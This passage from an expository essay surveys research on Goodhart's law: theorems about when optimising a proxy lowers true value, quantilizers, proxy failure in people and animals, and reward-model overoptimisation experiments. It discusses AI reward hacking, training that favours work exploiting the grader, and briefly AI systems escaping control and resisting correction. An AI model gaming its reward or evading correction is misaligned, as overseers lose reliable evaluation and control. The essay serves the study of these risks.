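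The power law above shows how. Suppose the original model's answers score over 1,000 one time in a billion. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves exactly as before, raises the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead gives answers that score over a million, once in every 100,000 answers, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is about 0.0003. Since the other 99,999 answers come from the old behaviour, V hardly changes unless the rare answers are enormously good or bad. With a bell curve, a score over 1,000 is so improbable that giving such answers 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

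The theorem proves that these policies exist, not that training will find them. It can't be a result about exact maximisation, because the penalised objective has no maximum here; for every policy, there is a better one. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case V might grow too. A training algorithm learns only from the answers it tries, and it is unlikely to find an answer with a probability of one in a billion billion unless a series of slightly less extreme answers leads to it.

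Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and the error are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective reaches any level of V as the penalty weakens. This theorem does require exact maximisation, and it shows that the perfect optimiser is safe under those conditions. For an optimiser that accepts anything above a threshold, they found the same contrast between light and heavy tails, under slightly stricter conditions.

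They then looked for heavy tails in open-source reward models. One model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores on 30,000 random strings of text were harder to interpret. A search found strings with unusually high scores, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce them. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have meant a divergence of about 13 from Llama's usual output and raised the average score by less than 0.03. That reward model's error is therefore probably light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

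### Errors that depend on the value

V should not fall if the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, yet experimenters have repeatedly measured V falling as they optimised a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in these experiments are not independent of V.

They illustrate how much independence matters with a proxy whose errors are never biased and never heavy-tailed. V follows the standard bell curve. Ordinary plans, with a V between −1 and 1, have an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error at all. To score 10, an excellent plan would need a V of 10, which practically never occurs. An ordinary plan needs an error of 9 or more, which is unusual but far more likely. The top scorers are therefore almost all ordinary plans, and no amount of selection will raise their average V above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0,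 but it should be 1, because an ordinary plan with a V near 1 needs the smallest error.)

Selection would favour harm if the plans with large errors were the harmful ones, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case. There, the error averages zero and has the same standard deviation at every level of V, but its tail gets thicker as V decreases. As selection gets stronger, the average V of the selected candidates falls without limit.

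*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two kinds of dependence between V and the error in detail. In one, V and the error follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. If U and V are positively correlated before selection, raising the threshold for U always raises the average V of the candidates above it. U becomes less useful for choosing among those top candidates, but their average V still rises, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign.

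In the other case, V is never below 0 and averages 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be large when V is small. Plans that score above a high threshold *m* have an average V of roughly 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, V averages about 0.01 if *b* is 3 and 0.001 if *b* is 4. The lighter tail leads to a lower average V because only a plan with a very small V is then likely to have such a large error. So when the error depends on V, knowing which tail is heavier is not enough to predict the result.

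El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where the dependence comes from the designers' misunderstanding of people. An algorithm recommends content to a user, asks whether the user would have liked more or less of some quality, and adjusts. The user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the designers' test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. Choosing one version out of 100,000 applies about 17 bits of optimisation pressure, and none of the versions involved planning.

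### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

In many real problems, the error depends on V because improving one thing uses up resources that something else needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a robot's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot changes the world gradually and can take any path, as long as U eventually approaches its highest possible value.

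If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its lowest level. Otherwise U would not yet be at its maximum, because the robot could still raise it by taking a little more from an attribute the proxy omits and using those resources for one it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then gave a condition, called compactness, under which the robot will eventually push V below any given level, however low, if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. The condition is roughly that no attribute can keep increasing or decreasing for ever without either resources running out or V falling below a given level.

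The theorems depend on the assumption that the robot in this model eventually reaches the maximum of U, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call complete optimisation. The robot need not be an argmax planner. It can get there in small steps and without planning ahead, so the model could equally describe a training process or a government department.

#### Neth's corrections

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming) that compactness is the wrong condition. His main example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), both non-negative. V is *x* + *y*, but beauty is hard to measure, so U is just *x*. Resources limit the world to states where 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> is at most 20. Maximising U gives no beauty and a happiness of about 4.25, so V is also about 4.25.

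V falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 units of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the proxy does harm. The outcome also depends on how low beauty can fall. If it could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and V would end at about −5.7.

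Compactness is also too strict, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales V to stay between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The robot ends up in the same bad state, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible V has more than the minimum of some neglected attribute. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, but may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if, for some neglected attribute, the world now has more than the minimum and every possible state with the minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

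Both conditions hold when the world starts with 3 units of each attribute, since any state without beauty has a V of at most 4.25. Actual Balance fails when the world starts with 2 units of each. Actual Balance is more plausible than compactness as an assumption about our world, because it requires only that we could not make up for losing all of some unmeasured good. It also requires only a ranking of states as better or worse, not a numerical scale for V.

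Neth acknowledges that these results are about the long run and don't show how quickly V falls. The speed can matter a lot. In his example, the optimiser might increase happiness for as long as it can without reducing beauty, and only then start to trade one for the other.

| Stage | Starting from 3 and 3 | Starting from 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | V = 6 | V = 4 |
| Happiness can't rise further without a loss of beauty | V = 6.58 | V = 6 |
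| Happiness reaches 4 and beauty is 2 | V = 6 | V = 6 |
| U reaches its maximum | V = 4.25 | V = 4.25 |

Raising happiness from 4 to 4.25 units removes the last 2 units of beauty. An optimiser that stopped at 94% of the highest possible U would have done no harm from the first starting point and would have raised V by half from the second. All the net damage happens in the last 6%. A different limit on resources would move the turning point, so 94% is not a general rule, but the example shows that whether an optimiser converges to the maximum can determine whether it does net harm.

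### Unhackable proxies and early stopping

A stricter standard is that raising U should never lower V. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves general results about when reinforcement learning allows a policy that hacks the reward. A very small example shows the basic difficulty.

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and a hall. V counts every minute of cleaning equally, but U counts a minute in the hall as 0.9 of a minute in the kitchen. If the robot gives up 10 minutes in the hall for 9.5 extra minutes in the kitchen, U rises by 0.5 and V falls by 0.5, so the proxy U is hackable. Almost any difference in the weights would allow an exchange like this if the robot can adjust its time freely. If it could choose only between three fixed schedules, U and V might rank them in the same order, and the proxy would then be unhackable.

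But hackability alone doesn't imply danger. A proxy is hackable if *some* improvement in U would lower V. This definition assumes nothing about the optimiser, so it doesn't predict what an optimiser will do. If the robot has one hour and maximises U, for example, it spends the whole hour in the kitchen, and V is 60, the highest it can be.

Geometry helps to predict when raising U will lower V. U and V can be pictured as directions on a map, and the optimiser as a walker who always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, every step across open ground also raises V. When the walker meets a wall, which represents a constraint such as a limit on resources, they have to follow it. If the wall leads them more than 90 degrees away from V, V falls.

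A comment on *All I know is Goodhart*, an essay about agents that know their proxy is flawed, gives a numerical example. V is *x* + 2*y*, U is *x*, and *x* + *y* can't exceed 20. The walker starts with *x* at 2 and *y* at 10, so V is 22. V rises to 30 as the walker reaches the limit at *x* = 10. After that, each extra unit of *x* takes away a unit of *y*, and V falls to 20 when *x* reaches 20. The directions of U and V are 63 degrees apart, and following the limit turns the walker another 45 degrees away from V, for a total of 108 degrees.

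This suggests a rule for stopping. Suppose the designers don't know V but are confident that its direction is within some angle of U's. V can't fall while that angle plus the angle between the optimiser's path and U is less than 90 degrees, so they can let the optimiser continue until the sum reaches 90 degrees. The same geometry applies to simple reinforcement learning problems, because an agent's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Neth notes that Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend early stopping to avoid over-optimisation. He favours a similar policy for human institutions, which would stop and look for a better proxy once things start getting worse. That policy requires people to notice when V is falling, and he warns that the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

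#### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking with proxies that are correlated with the things people care about but measure none of them. Kwa and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work showed that a KL penalty on an agent's individual actions may not prevent reward hacking, and proposed a penalty on changes in the situations the agent gets into. This makes sense because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations, as when a driver makes one unusual turn and spends the rest of the day in another town.

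A short calculation shows how far a correlation can be trusted. Measure U and V on scales where each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 under the old behaviour, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Then U can be written as

U = *r*V + √(1 − *r*²) × Z,

where Z is the part of U that is uncorrelated with V. Changing the behaviour can raise the average of Z by at most √χ². Here χ² is a measure of how much the behaviour has changed: the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, under the old behaviour, minus 1. It follows that the new average of V is at least

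(average of U − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*.

Suppose *r* is 0.9, U follows a bell curve, and someone keeps the top 10% of outcomes by U. Then χ² is 9, U averages 1.75, and V must average at least 0.5. If they keep only the top 1%, χ² is 99 and the minimum for V is negative, so a correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any improvement. The actual result could be much better than this minimum. The calculation needs no assumption about independence or tails, so it also covers cases like the recommendation algorithm, where the error depended on V.

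### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an optimiser designed to apply limited pressure. Demski and Garrabrant explain it in *Robust Delegation*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its designers supply a "trusted" distribution over actions, such as those a careful person might take. The quantilizer ranks those actions by U, keeps the top fraction *f*, and chooses one of them at random according to the trusted distribution.

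Suppose that actions from the trusted distribution are overestimated by *c* on average. The quantilizer's choice will then be overestimated by at most *c*/*f* on average, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Write *P*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and *e*(*a*) for the amount by which U overestimates it, counting an underestimate as zero. The sum of *P*(*a*) × *e*(*a*) over all actions is then *c*.
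2. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, so it chooses any action with a probability of at most *P*(*a*)/*f*.
3. Its average overestimate is therefore at most the sum of *P*(*a*)/*f* × *e*(*a*), which is *c*/*f*.

In the worst case, every overestimated action is in the fraction the quantilizer keeps. If the average overestimate across all actions is $1, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% will be wrong by at most $10 on average, and one that keeps the top millionth may be wrong by $1 million on average. If the average overestimate is *c* dollars, designers who can accept an average error of *r* dollars should set the fraction kept, *f*, to *c*/*r*.

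In the ten-action example, the average overestimate across the actions is about $20. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate keeps one tenth of the actions, so the bound on the overestimate is about $200, and the actual overestimate was about $117. Choosing at random among the five actions with the highest estimates lowers the bound to about $41. Those five include about two bad actions on average, so the agent loses about $1.50 per decision instead of $17.

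The bound holds whatever the shape of the errors and however they depend on V, but its premises are hard to meet. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate *c*. They also worry that designers would be tempted to keep lowering *f*, because performance would seem to improve until the system suddenly failed. A quantilizer would also have no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

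Reasoning about its own errors may not help an agent avoid this. In *All I know is Goodhart*, an agent knows that what people want equals its proxy plus some unknown error, and that any error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The possible errors cancel out, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts. If it also knows that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel, and it will not simply maximise the proxy. But one reader objected that the agent might find a different policy that scores almost as high on the proxy and is just as bad.

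| Result | How the optimiser works | How thorough it has to be | Can V end up worse than without optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, independent errors | Keeps the top scorers | Bounded selection can be enough, though the theorems describe the limit | No |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors where V is small | Keeps everything above a threshold | Bounded selection can be enough, though the theorem describes the limit | Yes |
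| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails and a KL penalty | Any method | No requirement, since the theorem only proves that bad policies exist | Not settled by the theorem |
| Kwa and colleagues, light tails and a KL penalty | Maximises the penalised score | Exact maximisation | No, V rises without limit as the penalty weakens |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Changes the world gradually | Convergence to the maximum of U | Yes, if neglected attributes can fall far enough |
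| Neth, Actual Balance | Changes the world gradually | Convergence to the maximum of U | Yes |
| Quantilizer bound | Samples from the top fraction | Bounded selection | Yes, but the average overestimate is at most *c*/*f* |

### Does imperfect training make the problem worse?

Turner objected that Goodhart arguments assume a perfect maximiser, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the imperfection of training is part of the problem. They criticise the belief that a trained model optimises the objective its developers trained it on, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption.

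Maier and colleagues list three reasons why training doesn't fully optimise its objective. The network may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error). The training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet (estimation error). The algorithm stops before it finds the best settings for the data it has (optimisation error). The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers wanted. They conclude that the gap between intention and behaviour is unavoidable, that a strong Goodhart effect is a "plausible default" under continued optimisation, and that a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI is therefore necessary.

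They are right that the gap is unavoidable and that the danger doesn't require an argmax planner, since selection by training can supply the pressure. But the three errors don't all affect the argument in the same way. As they say, only estimation error changes the objective that training pursues. Optimisation error means that training falls short of the maximum of U, and in Neth's example all the net harm came from the final approach to that maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the optimiser reaches the maximum. If training never reaches it, that premise is false, so this kind of imperfection weakens the case for disaster.

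Maier and colleagues also state that none of the three errors can be negative, but optimisation error can be, because they measure it by performance in new situations. A model whose training is stopped early often performs better in new situations than one that fits its training data as closely as possible, which is one reason developers stop early.

The step from an unavoidable gap to a strong Goodhart effect relies on results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi. Maier and colleagues read these papers as suggesting that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error has a heavier tail than V, though they acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular distributions. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed in their tail comparisons that the error is independent of V, and they say their theorems do not apply to deployed algorithms, where the error probably does depend on V. Majka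 and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and found a case where a lighter tail does more harm.

The two papers also use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mean that U and V become negatively correlated among the top candidates. If the error is independent, V is still no worse than it would be under a random choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi mean that V falls to its lowest possible value. A heavy-tailed, independent error is enough only for the first, milder effect, but Maier and colleagues need something closer to the second.

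Another difficulty is that the thickness of the error's tail depends on the scale someone uses for U. Replacing each score with its logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged, so a process that keeps the top 1% will keep exactly the same candidates, with exactly the same V. But it can turn a heavy tail into a light one. Maier and colleagues make a similar change when they define their proxy as e<sup>−loss</sup>. For the usual kinds of loss, which are never negative, this proxy always lies between 0 and 1. An error that was independent of V and had an unlimited upper tail would sometimes push it above 1, so the theorems about such errors can't apply to it. (The scale does matter when training balances the score against a KL penalty, because then the size of a score affects how much divergence it can pay for.)

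They expect heavy tails because human preferences are complicated, so the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. But many directions alone don't imply a heavy tail, since many small, independent errors add up to something close to a bell curve, which has a light tail. A stronger reason would be a mechanism that makes large errors go with low values, such as competition for resources or an algorithm's ability to change its user's tastes. There are theorems about those mechanisms, but they depend on facts about the particular system.

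Maier and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down V. A good correlation in testing therefore doesn't show that further optimisation is safe, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang also conclude. But not knowing how the error is distributed is no evidence that the bad case is the default. The final step, from a strong Goodhart effect to AI systems that escape human control, also requires that such systems come to seek power and resist correction. None of the theorems about tails implies this, and Maier and colleagues present it as a separate assumption.

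## Proxy failure in people, institutions and animals

The theorems don't establish whether real-world errors have the shapes that do harm. People, organisations and animals provide some evidence, because they are part of the world they act in, consider only a few options and rely largely on habit. Turner cites humans as proof that imperfect values need not end in disaster, but his critics argue that addicts and cults prove even a modest search can find something ruinous.

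In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began paying for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails were soon running through the city, and some people started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

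In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), John, Caldwell and colleagues argue that the same mechanism underlies addiction, grade inflation and some animal signals. They call it proxy failure and use the term for any divergence between U and V, however small.

### Two conditions

In each of their cases, something rewards or selects candidates by a proxy.

| Case | What rewards or selects | V | U | What it rewards or selects |
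|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | The colonial government | Fewer rats | Tails delivered | Residents |
| Sales department | Its managers | Revenue | Phone calls made | Salespeople |
| Opossum birth | The mother | Healthy offspring | Speed in reaching a teat | Newborns |
| Addiction | The brain's system for setting priorities | The person's wellbeing | Dopamine signals | Neural patterns that represent actions |

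John and colleagues say that pressure towards proxy failure arises when two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for whatever it measures, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising U without raising V to the same degree. Suppose it takes an hour to hunt down a rat in the sewers and ten minutes of work to raise one at home. If each tail earns one cent, breeding rats pays six times as much per hour as hunting them, and it also increases the number of rats.

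Neither condition requires a planner or a utility function. If candidates vary at random and the ones with high U survive, easy ways of raising U will spread without anybody looking for them.

Better measurement would not remove the problem entirely, because whoever sets a proxy can observe only some things and has to decide before the results are in. Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) gives the example of journals, which would ideally know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but nobody has that information in time.

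The account is a way of organising cases and has no general mathematical model behind it. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure. They also chose examples in which something went wrong, so the examples can't show how often proxies fail.

### Opossums and red feathers

Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats. In 1920 the zoologist Carl Hartman watched 18 newborn opossums reach their mother's pouch and compete for 13 teats. Newborns that don't get a teat die. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for health, and suggest that newborns have evolved to be fast at the expense of the rest of their development. Their forelimbs are exceptionally strong at birth, and a weak newborn that has put its energy into them can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly.

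Keeping 13 out of 18 newborns is less than half a bit of optimisation pressure. Over a hundred generations, this pressure could add up to at most 47 bits, even though opossums don't plan any of it. But the newborns' forelimbs are weak evidence of proxy failure, because a newborn would need them to climb to the pouch even if it had no rivals.

Colour signals are a better case because biologists have found the mechanism that raises U (colour) without V (health). Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and biologists often regard red carotenoid pigments as a reliable sign of health. But some male fish make a different red pigment that may take fewer resources to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. The females cannot always tell the difference.

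### Altered answers in Chicago

Schools provide an unusually well-measured human case. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had changed their pupils' answers on standardised tests. They combined two signs of cheating:

- A class's scores rose unexpectedly in one year, and the gain disappeared the next.
- The answer sheets had suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

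A very good teacher might produce a large gain in test scores, but the pupils should keep most of it, and they would not all give the same string of answers. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classes where scores rose and then fell unusually sharply and pupils' answers were unusually alike. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure was probably higher, because their method missed some altered answer sheets and they did not look for subtler kinds of cheating.

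In 1996 Chicago raised the stakes of the tests, especially for low-scoring pupils and schools. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones. Teachers cheated less where cheating was harder, as in mixed-grade classes whose pupils sat two different exams at once. They also cheated less where they had less to gain because the official results left out many of their pupils' scores.

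Teachers did not have to search widely to find a way to cheat. Rubbing out wrong answers is an obvious trick, and a teacher may use it without having considered any other. The amount of cheating depended on how much the score mattered, as the idea of optimisation pressure predicts. But even under the new rules, most classrooms showed no sign of this kind of cheating.

### What the commentators dispute

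The journal published 20 commentaries on the article by John and colleagues, along with their response. One dispute was about whose goal counts. One commentator, Nonacs, argued that a peahen who chooses a beautiful mate may not be making a mistake. If her sons inherit his beauty, they will attract mates too, so beauty is part of what she needs. Another, Pernu, wrote of addiction that "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's a success". He wanted to stop using the language of goals and agents and describe everything as control systems.

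John and colleagues reply that proxy failure is always relative to a stated goal. They compare the peahen's population with one on another island, where predators catch every male with an unusually long tail. The second population wastes less energy on tails and would be fitter on average, even though each peahen on the first island chose well for herself. Shah raised the same issue about Turner's diamond agent, which could fail by our standards even if it succeeded by its own.

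Several commentators gave examples of measures that had been poor from the start. In their response, John and colleagues call this open proxy failure. They call it closed proxy failure when a measure gets worse because something optimises it, and only this kind is Goodhart's law. Relying more heavily on a crude measure may still help in the open case but tends to make things worse in the closed one.

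The dispute most relevant to Turner's objection was whether a system needs a single scale of value. John and colleagues maintain that any system that chooses consistently acts as if it had one, however many measures go into its choices. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, and separately Sacco, replied that organisms need not be consistent. An animal might have separate drives for water and carbohydrates that rank the same foods differently. John and colleagues accept that several conflicting proxies can slow proxy failure or make it less likely. This gives some support to Turner's hope that a bundle of shards is safer than one utility function, as long as the shards don't share errors.

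### What people do with their own rewards

Most people know that heroin would feel extremely good, but most never try it. On Turner's view, this is because reward shapes what a learner comes to want without becoming the thing it wants. Someone who has never taken heroin has no learned attraction to it, but they care about their family and work and can foresee what the drug would do to both.

John and colleagues agree that most people consciously restrain their impulses to use drugs, but add that laws and social pressure help. Heroin is illegal, expensive and frightening, so abstinence is only partly evidence about the structure of human values. People routinely fool their reward systems when doing so is cheap and legal. For example, the sweetener aspartame binds to the same receptor on the tongue as sugar and has about 200 times the effect. Sweetness evolved as a sign of energy in food, and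 people choose aspartame because it tastes sweet without providing that energy.

This example supports both sides. People who drink diet cola are getting what they want, so the exaggerated stimulus hasn't harmed them by their own standards. But if evolution corresponds to training, then training has produced an agent that understands what its sense of taste was for and deliberately defeats that purpose.

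Turner's other evidence was that people with somewhat different values seldom regard the difference as a catastrophe. He was confident that a vastly more intelligent version of himself would still be good to his brother. One critic answered that he couldn't know this by introspection, because whatever he used to notice that he was failing his brother would itself be a proxy and might fail too. Turner replied that he also expected his brother, given the same power, to create a good future for him, even though his brother surely has an imperfect idea of what Turner wants. The critic allowed that this might be true but still distrusted introspection, because a five-year-old's definite beliefs about his future self can turn out wrong.

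Even if Turner is right about his brother, we may not learn much about AI from the example. Another participant pointed out that any two humans are practically identical compared with the full range of possible minds. If designers could specify a U as close to human values as one brother's are to another's, they should use it at once, but nobody knows how to specify one. The example suggests that small errors can be harmless, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce only small errors.

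### Addicts, believers and victims

In an addict, the optimising happens mainly through learning. When something turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the neural connections behind whatever the person just perceived or did, and these connections compete more successfully for attention and time. Many addictive drugs interfere with this signal directly, so the connections that lead to drug-taking grow stronger whether or not the drug benefits the person. Repeated use makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and finds everything else less appealing.

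An addict doesn't have to choose plans by how much dopamine they would release, and may never have heard of dopamine, so addiction is compatible with Turner's claim that people don't aim at reward. It resembles Wentworth's fake diamond, where a mistaken reward strengthens an attraction that then genuinely motivates the agent. Addiction also shows that reflection can achieve little once the attraction exists, because many addicts foresee the harm and want to stop, but continue.

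Dai cited scams, cults and crazy ideologies against Turner, who answered that in most such cases other people are optimising against the victim. This is true of fraud by definition. At the American bank Wells Fargo, for example, excessive sales incentives led staff to open accounts for customers without their knowledge. Turner's answer is partly true of addiction, since companies design and market products to be hard to resist. But people became addicted to alcohol long before anyone could have designed it to be addictive.

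The answer is weakest for sincere believers. Dai accepted that some movements, possibly including Scientology, may be deliberate attempts to exploit people, but he also mentioned Heaven's Gate. In 1997, 39 members of that group killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft. Their leader was among them, so he does not seem to have been deceiving the others for his own benefit.

Turner himself remarked that the major religions have presumably been optimised to spread without anyone intending it. The versions of an idea that attract the most believers survive, much as the fastest opossums do. So the "adversary" may just be selection among ideas, which can happen wherever many minds exchange them. Many AI systems that shared their conclusions could be exposed to this selection even if no participant was hostile.

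Dai also compared the problem to charitable funding. Funders have to judge many proposals, some of them written to exploit the funders' weaknesses, yet nobody concludes that charitable funding is hopeless. Funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner replied that funders must do this because people who want their money already exist, whereas somebody designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add such people to it. That is sensible advice about what an AI should want, but a developer who trains an AI by grading its work is still in the funder's position, because training will favour work that exploits the grader even if the AI has no interest in grades.

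### Why the damage is usually limited

These cases refute all three claims in Turner's remark, at least for mild failures. Proxies fail for agents that don't search exhaustively, have no single explicit utility function and live inside their world. The cases don't show that proxy failure leads to catastrophe, since Hanoi ended up with more rats and Chicago with some false test scores. Whether that should reassure anyone about AI depends on what kept the damage small.

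Weak optimisation can help limit proxy failure. The Lincoln Electric company once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. In economic models, the best rewards are weaker when people can distort the measure, and John and colleagues think this explains why so many firms pay fixed wages. AI developers could also optimise less strongly, though they would lose some performance.

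People also have limited power. A Hanoi resident who had spent a year thinking about how to exploit the rat bounty could hardly have done anything worse than breed more rats. In the model that Neth analyses, the harm depends on how far a neglected good can fall, and one person can seldom reduce it much. This protection would weaken as AI systems ran in more copies and gained more access to the world.

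Competition can limit proxy failure too. If a sales department inflates its figures, the firm loses money, and either the managers step in or the firm goes bankrupt. In an apocryphal story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced millions of flimsy, useless ones, and when it was rewarded for weight instead, it made one gigantic nail. A firm with competitors would have lost its customers and gone out of business. But markets correct only the failures that cost a firm money, so they don't stop a factory from polluting a river when doing so is profitable.

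Competition can also keep a bad proxy in place. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, but no other university followed, students began to rank it lower, and it eventually gave up. Athletes have agreed to ban doping, but newborn opossums cannot agree to grow smaller forelimbs, even though this would save them all energy.

Where competition works, it eliminates the failures. This is tolerable when a bankrupt firm leaves the rest of the economy intact, but the damage can spread further. In nature, a preference for extravagant ornaments may raise a whole species' risk of extinction. Rival AI systems could hold one another in check only if they didn't share the same errors and the others could still respond after the first serious failure.

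Oversight worked in Chicago because the cheats left patterns that outsiders could find. Drug companies and regulators spent much of the twentieth century outwitting each other, yet medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. In both cases the overseers could detect the problem and had the power to act. The commentator Moldoveanu argued that the people being measured usually see more of the task, spend more time on it and think harder about it than those who measure them. A very capable AI would have an even greater advantage over its overseers.

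One of Turner's critics argued that even human kindness depends on oversight. He thought a medieval person given godlike power would probably have imposed some religious or national ideal on the people they loved. In his view, modern people are better at caring because generations of people objected to the bad care they received and could force their carers to listen. Another participant replied that people in the past were just less educated, and that the ancient Greeks already valued more than pleasure. Nobody has ever had godlike power, so history can't show who is right. But if the critic is right, an AI that people could no longer overrule would lack one of the things that made human values safe.

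**Human values** are the explanation that favours Turner, because an agent that wants the true goal (V) has no motive to exploit the proxy (U). A doctor who uses three quick questions to recognise a heart attack has little reason to game them, because she wants the right diagnosis. The commentator Fernández-Dols described an experiment in which participants gamed instructions that seemed arbitrary, but stopped when the instructions were clear and fair. Such people show that agents of this kind are possible, but their motives come from evolution and upbringing, which AI training does not reproduce.

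The Chicago results only slightly help us distinguish between these explanations. More teachers cheated when the stakes were raised. The higher stakes are unlikely to have changed what teachers cared about, so those who started cheating had previously held back because of the incentives. The teachers who never cheated may have cared about their pupils, feared getting caught or had too little to gain, and we can't tell which from their pupils' answer sheets.

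## Training experiments: proxy failure without a built-in planner

People who train AI systems can do something close to raising the stakes of a test gradually and checking at every step what has been learned, which nobody could do with Chicago's tests. The AI systems need not contain a planner.

These experiments are good evidence of whether V falls, but much weaker evidence of whether the trained system has come to *aim* at a high score, which is the part Turner disputes.

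### A machine in place of the judges

Asking people to judge a hundred thousand pairs of answers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and they treated its scores as the truth, V. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, each of which served as a proxy, U.

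They then optimised a language model's answers against U in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model itself, step by step, towards answers that the proxy scores highly. With both methods V rose at first and later fell, while U kept rising. Two formulas fitted the results well:

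- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the average gold score, scaled so that the original language model averages 0 and one standard deviation equals 1. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised behaviour and the original. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

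For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can calculate what the first formula implies for any *n*. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Average V of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

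Under the best-of-*n* formula, V returns to its starting level at twice its peak distance, whatever the constants. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it does so at about 2.7 times its peak distance, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted V well, which is a better reason to trust it than a good fit made afterwards to all the data.

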